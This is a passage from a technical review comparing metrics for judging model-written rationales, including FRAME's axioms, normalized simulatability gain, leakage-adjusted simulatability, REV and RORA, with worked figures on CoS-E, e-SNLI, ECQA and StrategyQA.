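The true accuracy was probably below 35%. To reach 35%, the treatment model would have needed to score 100% with the reference rationale. Given the reference score of 23.83, the control model would then have scored 76%, which is hard to believe for a network that learned English from 7,610 questions.

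Human rationales do have a handicap here, because they support the gold label and so point to a different answer from the task model's whenever the model made a mistake. The gold label has the same handicap, which makes it a useful comparison. GH-PRED's treatment model did as well with human rationales as with the gold label (1.43 and 1.45), while NP-GH-PRED's did only about half as well with the rationales as with the label. The pattern is the same on CoS-E v1.11, where NP-GH-PRED's ratios were 3.28 for human rationales and 1.64 for the gold label.

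So NP-GH-PRED may be unable to interpret most of the rationales it scores on CoS-E. This would also explain its high MARs of 2.04 and 2.26, because a treatment model that can copy a label but can't interpret a sentence will make the reference rationale score far better than any other. Axiom 1 rewards that gap and doesn't require a metric to tell a good ordinary rationale from a bad one.

e-SNLI doesn't have this problem to the same degree. There, NP-GH-PRED's ratios were 1.25 for human rationales and 1.18 for the gold label, so with far more training data the simulator did learn to use full sentences.

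Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator without pretraining also resembles the task model less, which makes its scores weaker evidence of faithfulness. On CoS-E the problem may be worse than they suggest, since a simulator that can't interpret "People keep the lanterns they own at home" can't measure how well the sentence supports the answer "house" either.

### Dividing by the room left

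There is another way to deal with a strong control model, which is to keep it and adjust the score. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, do this with Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

The numerator is ordinary simulatability, and the denominator is the largest improvement still possible. An NSG of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative value means they misled the predictor. Mayne and colleagues divide by the possible improvement because a high baseline leaves little to gain, as the e-SNLI figures also suggest.

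Their test differs from FRAME's in what the simulator predicts. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. The simulator, which they call the predictor, sees the question and answer, then predicts the model's answer for a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. Since the predictor already has the model's first answer in both cases, an explanation helps only if it reveals something about how the model decides.

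They drew the similar cases, which had at most two features changed, from seven existing datasets, including medical records, employee data and moral dilemmas. This gave 7,000 pairs of questions. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and averaged the results over five predictors.

Every model's explanations raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 points (an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%). A model's own explanations raised NSG by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer. Any capable model's explanation could therefore provide most of the benefit, and a small part was specific to the model explaining itself.

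Some failures don't show in the averages. On the moral dilemmas, the mean NSG was only 6.0%, and Gemma 3 12B's was −30.4%.

Limited room for improvement is still a problem with these much stronger simulators. Qwen3-32B, the weakest predictor without explanations, improved from 65.0% to 76.9% with them, while Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest, improved from 79.4% to 84.2%. The raw gains of 11.9 and 4.8 points differ by a factor of 2.5. Dividing each gain by the room left for improvement gives 34% and 23%, which removes much of the difference but not all of it. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, likewise found that explanations made the clearest difference where the simulator did poorly without them. Other researchers have begun to use NSG, including in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026).

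Applying the division to FRAME's e-SNLI results requires the treatment accuracy, which the paper doesn't list. If it was exactly 100%, every NSG for the reference rationale would be 1, and the differences between the two metrics and between right and wrong answers would vanish. If it was 99%, the figures would be:

| Metric and questions | Raw score | Room left | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GH-PRED, task model right | 4.05 | 5.05 | 0.80 |
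| GH-PRED, task model wrong | 37.03 | 38.03 | 0.97 |
| NP-GH-PRED, task model right | 54.74 | 55.74 | 0.98 |
| NP-GH-PRED, task model wrong | 54.88 | 55.88 | 0.98 |

GH-PRED's score for wrong answers was nine times its score for right ones. Dividing the scores by the control accuracy reduces that ratio to about 1.2. The rationales would stay in the same order, because the control accuracy is the same for all of them. The simulators would also keep the pretraining that lets them process full sentences. Chan and colleagues didn't test a version like this.

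The NSG would have its own weakness on easy tasks. In the first row, where there are only 5 points of room for improvement, a one-point drop in treatment accuracy would lower the NSG from 0.80 to 0.60. Mayne and colleagues warn that the measure becomes noisier as this room shrinks, so it works best on questions that the control model often gets wrong.

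## Rationales that only restate the label

A model that predicts "house" and gives "house" as its reason has explained nothing, but FRAME's first axiom requires a metric to score that rationale above every rationale with a different meaning. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) proposed a metric that should score it at about zero. Xiang Ren co-wrote both papers, which came out three months apart.

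In the first version of their paper, Chan and colleagues defend the label as a tool for analysing metrics, without claiming that it is a good explanation. In the second, they concede that it contains very little information about how a model or a person reasons. They conclude that consistency alone can't capture faithfulness or plausibility, and that future work should move beyond it.

The defence works as long as the label is only a test case, because a consistency metric that doesn't rank the label first is flawed. It stops working when someone uses the metric to choose between rationales or to train a model, since the best strategy is then to repeat the answer. Hase and colleagues anticipated this when they trained models to write explanations that would help a simulator. They penalised explanations that let the simulator predict the answer without the question. For one model on CoS-E,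 the share of such explanations fell from 85.58% to 75.21%.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase and colleagues don't regard label leakage as a defect in itself, because a good explanation often makes the answer obvious. They estimate that about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and 97% of those in e-SNLI leak the label. What they wanted to measure was how much an explanation contributes apart from giving the answer away. Their metric, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), has three steps:

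1. Show the simulator the rationale without the question. If it predicts the task model's label correctly, count the rationale as leaking.
2. Compute simulatability separately for the leaking and the nonleaking rationales.
3. Average the two results with equal weight, whatever the sizes of the groups.

$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\text{sim}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{sim}_{\text{nonleaking}}\right)$$

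The equal weights prevent the leaking group from dominating the score, but they make each rationale in the smaller group count for more. If 97% of rationales leak, each nonleaking one counts about 32 times as much as each leaking one. If all leak, the nonleaking group is empty and LAS is undefined.

The simulator also sorts some rationales incorrectly. Hase and colleagues checked 600 examples by hand, including 214 that the simulator had classed as nonleaking. They judged that 87 of those 214 did leak.

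The first version of the FRAME paper tests LAS, which adjusts for label leakage, on the reference rationale. The adjustment raised the score from −1.70 to 13.46 on e-SNLI and lowered it from 17.93 to −1.66 on CoS-E v1.0. The unadjusted scores are those of GH-GOLD, the metric whose simulators learn from gold labels.

On CoS-E, the reference rationale scored 26.76 where it leaked the label and −30.08 where it didn't. The adjusted score is the average of the two, −1.66. The unadjusted score was 17.93, which implies that roughly 84% of the questions were in the leaking group. The other 16% had little weight in the unadjusted score but half the weight in the adjusted one.

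The reference rationale always states the label, so it is odd that there was a nonleaking group at all. LAS classifies a rationale by whether the simulator succeeds, so a rationale that states "house" counts as nonleaking if the simulator predicts a different label from it. For this rationale, the nonleaking group therefore contains the cases where the simulator failed to copy the label, and LAS gives those cases half the weight.

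On e-SNLI the adjustment raised the score, so the smaller group must have done better than the larger one. The same kind of rationale gained 15 points on one dataset and lost almost 20 on the other, more because of the simulator than the rationale.

### How REV works

Chen and colleagues instead compare each rationale with a "vacuous rationale", a sentence that merely combines the question and the label. For the question of where to keep personal mushrooms fresh, with the label "refrigerator", the vacuous rationale is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They credit a rationale only for what it adds to that sentence.

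The calculation goes as follows:

1. Turn the question and the label into a vacuous sentence *b*. Chen and colleagues used a fine-tuned T5 model for commonsense questions, and a template followed by automatic paraphrasing for e-SNLI.
2. Train one evaluator to predict the correct label from the vacuous sentence alone.
3. Train a second evaluator to predict it from the vacuous sentence together with a human rationale.
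4. For the rationale under test, find the probability that each evaluator gives to the label it is meant to support, and subtract the logarithms.

$$\text{REV} = \log p_2(y \mid b, r) - \log p_1(y \mid b)$$

Here *p*₁ is the first evaluator's probability and *p*₂ is the second's. The label *y* can be a wrong prediction, in which case the vacuous sentence also contains the wrong answer.

In an invented example, the vacuous sentence is "A lantern that is not for sale is likely to be in a house", and the first evaluator gives "house" a probability of 0.60. With natural logarithms, three rationales might score like this:

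| Rationale | Second evaluator's probability for "house" (invented) | REV |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the lanterns they own at home. | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| House | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Lanterns are most useful in dark places. | 0.15 | −1.39 |

The vacuous sentence already contains the word "house", so repeating it should barely change the probability. REV then scores the sentence about lantern owners higher than the label, so by design it fails axiom 1, which requires the opposite.

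The average REV score over a dataset is an estimate of a quantity called conditional V-information:

$$\text{conditional V-information} = H(\text{label} \mid b) - H(\text{label} \mid b \text{ and } r)$$

Each *H* measures the uncertainty about the label that remains after a model reads the text, calculated as the lowest average −log *p*(*y*) that any model in a family *V* can reach. The difference is the uncertainty that the rationale removes when the model has the vacuous sentence. Ordinary information theory assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, but this version counts only information that a particular kind of model, such as T5, can use.

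### The evidence for REV

Most of the tests used ECQA, which has the same kind of questions as CoS-E but better human explanations. Chen and colleagues compared REV with two other metrics, LAS and the version of simulatability from Wiegreffe and colleagues. All three ranked human rationales highest. Vacuous sentences scored low on REV but high on the other two.

They also asked crowdworkers to judge rationales for 230 ECQA questions. Three workers decided whether each rationale justified the answer and, if so, how much information it added. From best to worst, the average ratings put the four kinds of rationale in this order:

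- written by people
- written by a model that had been given the correct answer
- written by a model after it had chosen its own answer
- written by a model before it chose its answer

REV produced the same order, while the other two metrics swapped the last two kinds. REV's advantage is narrow, since its averages for those two kinds were close, at 0.58 and 0.56.

The instructions told workers to give no credit for combining the question with the answer. The study therefore shows that REV measures what its authors intended, but not that readers would apply the same standard without being told to. In Hase and colleagues' earlier survey, workers rated explanations on a five-point scale, and label leakage was the best predictor of a high rating. Explanations that leaked the label scored slightly higher than those that didn't (2.58 against 2.44 on CoS-E and 3.21 against 3.02 on e-SNLI).

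Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people may want other things from a rationale besides support for the label and new information. On this point they cite a 2023 workshop paper by Brihi Joshi, Chan, Ren and others, *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*

REV also makes finer distinctions. LAS and the metric from Wiegreffe and colleagues can only give a single example a score of −1, 0 or 1, and a zero might mean that the rationale was useless or that the simulator didn't need it. On 250 rationales written by GPT-3, 56% of LAS scores and 60% of the other metric's scores were zero. In 80% of cases, REV was positive when human judges found support and not positive when they didn't.

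Another experiment scored the step-by-step reasoning that GPT-3 and Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA wrote before answering commonsense questions. GPT-3 answered 77% correctly and LaMDA 59%, but their average REV scores were 0.92 and 0.99. Both models wrote text that supported their answers, whether or not the answers were right, so Chen and colleagues recommend reporting REV alongside accuracy.

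### What REV gets wrong

REV doesn't measure whether a rationale is true. Chen and colleagues tested it on knowledge-base sentences that mentioned the right answer without explaining it. These averaged 0.26, against 1.14 for human rationales, so REV usually scored them lower. But for a question about where to put a car near your house, "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43, almost as high as the human rationale, which described a driveway as a place near the house and scored 0.48.

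It can also give a high score to a rationale with the fault it was built to detect. One question in the paper's appendix asks what is likely to happen if you do housework all day. The model answered "get tired" and gave the rationale "it's likely to happen if you are getting tired". This rationale adds almost nothing to the question and answer, yet it scored 1.36, well above the 0.79 average for human rationales on ECQA.

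The evaluators learn from human examples what a useful rationale looks like, so REV also depends on the quality of those examples. On CoS-E, whose human explanations are often noisy, rationales written by a model that knew the correct answer averaged 0.41, compared with 0.24 for the human ones. The choice of evaluator matters less for rankings, since four evaluator models gave different scores but put the four kinds of rationale in the same order.

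REV doesn't test faithfulness either, since an invented reason can be as informative as the real one.

Chen and colleagues briefly describe FRAME as a framework for evaluating automatic metrics, but object that neither it nor earlier metrics measure how much new information a rationale contains. That is true, though FRAME could be adapted to do so. A tester could still use the label as a reference rationale and change its expected score from the maximum to zero.

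### When the label leaks through REV

In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), including REV's lead author Hanjie Chen, ran a test of this kind. They made three variants of human rationales. One added the answer to the rationale, one was a vacuous sentence, and one consisted only of "The answer is" followed by the label. A good metric should give the first two rows below similar scores, both well above those of the last two.

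| Rationale | REV, StrategyQA | RORA, StrategyQA | REV, ECQA | RORA, ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | −0.038 | 0.115 | 0.284 | 1.30 |
| Human, with the answer added | 0.145 | 0.119 | 0.271 | 1.33 |
| Vacuous sentence | −0.005 | 0.043 | 0.013 | 0.325 |
| "The answer is ..." | 0.147 | 0.038 | −0.010 | 0.025 |

On ECQA, REV scores the stated label at about zero, as its design predicts. On StrategyQA, which consists of true-or-false questions such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, REV gives the stated label the highest score of the four, as FRAME's axiom 1 would require.

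The likely cause is that the first evaluator can usually, but not always, recover the answer from the vacuous sentence. "The answer is True" removes the remaining doubt. If this rationale makes the second evaluator certain, the rationale's score of 0.147 equals all the uncertainty that the vacuous sentence left, which means the first evaluator typically gave the right label a probability of about 86%. In that case, no kind of rationale could average much more than 0.147, however informative.

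If an evaluator always recovered the label from the vacuous sentence, REV would have nothing to measure, much as a strong control model limits simulatability. Something similar may have happened on e-SNLI, where human rationales averaged only 0.08. Chen and colleagues attribute that figure to rationales that follow a template. But an evaluator can easily infer "entailment" from one of their vacuous sentences, "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach".

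On multiple-choice questions, a rationale can exploit a different loophole by restating the question. Jiang and colleagues found that such rationales scored 0.436 on REV, higher than the 0.284 for human rationales on ECQA. The evaluators never receive the question separately, so they have to identify which words of the vacuous sentence are the answer. Including the question in the rationale probably helps them do that, although it doesn't explain the answer.

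RORA gives its evaluator the question and tries to make it ignore the leaking words:

1. Train a small, simple model to predict the label from the rationale alone, and find the words it relies on most. Such a model can't follow an argument, so those words are probably shortcuts.
2. Have a T5 model rewrite those words to suit each possible label, while the question and the correct answer stay the same. "The answer is True" can become "The answer is False" in an example whose answer is still "true".
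3. Train the evaluator on all the versions, with a penalty that pushes it to use only clues that work equally well in each of them.

The score is the log-probability of the label given the question and the rationale, minus its log-probability given the question alone. In the table, adding the answer to a human rationale barely changes this score, and rationales that only restate the answer score much lower.

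Jiang and colleagues also had people rate rationales that four models wrote for 229 StrategyQA questions. The raters ranked GPT-4 first, followed by GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Flan-T5 Large, and RORA produced the same ranking. REV ranked Flan-T5 Large first and GPT-3.5 last. For individual rationales, the correlation with human ratings was 0.36 for RORA and 0.05 for REV, so even RORA's score for a single rationale is unreliable.

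RORA's results depend on its settings. A threshold that is too lenient leaves leaking words in place, and a penalty that is too strong makes the evaluator discard useful content too, pushing every score towards zero. Like REV, RORA doesn't check whether rationales are factually correct.

### Simulators that solve the task themselves

REV and RORA both train evaluators specifically to assess rationales. Recent work often prompts an existing language model to act as the simulator instead, which brings back the problem of prior knowledge. Poché and colleagues studied this problem in September 2026, using Qwen-3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4 as simulators. The tasks included identifying people's professions from short biographies and deciding whether film reviews were positive.

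In the fullest version, the simulator saw 20 texts with the task model's predictions and explanations. It then predicted the task model's labels for 20 new texts without explanations. The task model had been wrong on half of the selected texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct answer would be expected to score 50%.

Simulators given only a task description and the class names scored above 70% on several datasets. They must have matched at least 40% of the task model's errors to score that high, without access to any of its predictions. Apparently, the same texts mislead both the simulators and the task model.

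Explanations changed few of the simulators' predictions. The gains were small for three of them, and Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern. Qwen-3.5-9B generally did worse when explicitly told to imitate another classifier. Poché and colleagues infer that the simulators mostly solve the task themselves, though they note that this doesn't prove the explanations went unused.

One remedy is to hide the class names, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class_0". The simulator then can't answer from general knowledge until it has inferred what each class means. Chan and colleagues' cipher had a similar purpose in their study with people.

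Poché and colleagues showed that an explanation can defeat this remedy by revealing the hidden class names. They tested concept-based explanations, which describe a model's internal features in words, and added a trivial one that only named the class. It matched Class_0 with "surgeon", so the simulator could go back to solving the task itself. This explanation beat every other concept-based method, although it contained no information about how the task model worked. They didn't compare it with free-text rationales under hidden class names.

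The class-naming explanation is nearly the same as FRAME's reference rationale, but Poché and colleagues use it for the opposite purpose. In FRAME, a metric passes if it ranks the label first. Poché and colleagues recommend including the label in any test with hidden class names to check for leakage, because a test that ranks it first may be rewarding leakage in the other explanations too. They also cite FRAME for the point that changing the simulator changes what the test evaluates.

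They also recommend using more of the task model's errors and choosing tasks that the simulator can't easily solve on its own. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering. A stronger simulator might make better use of explanations, but it would also answer more questions correctly without them.
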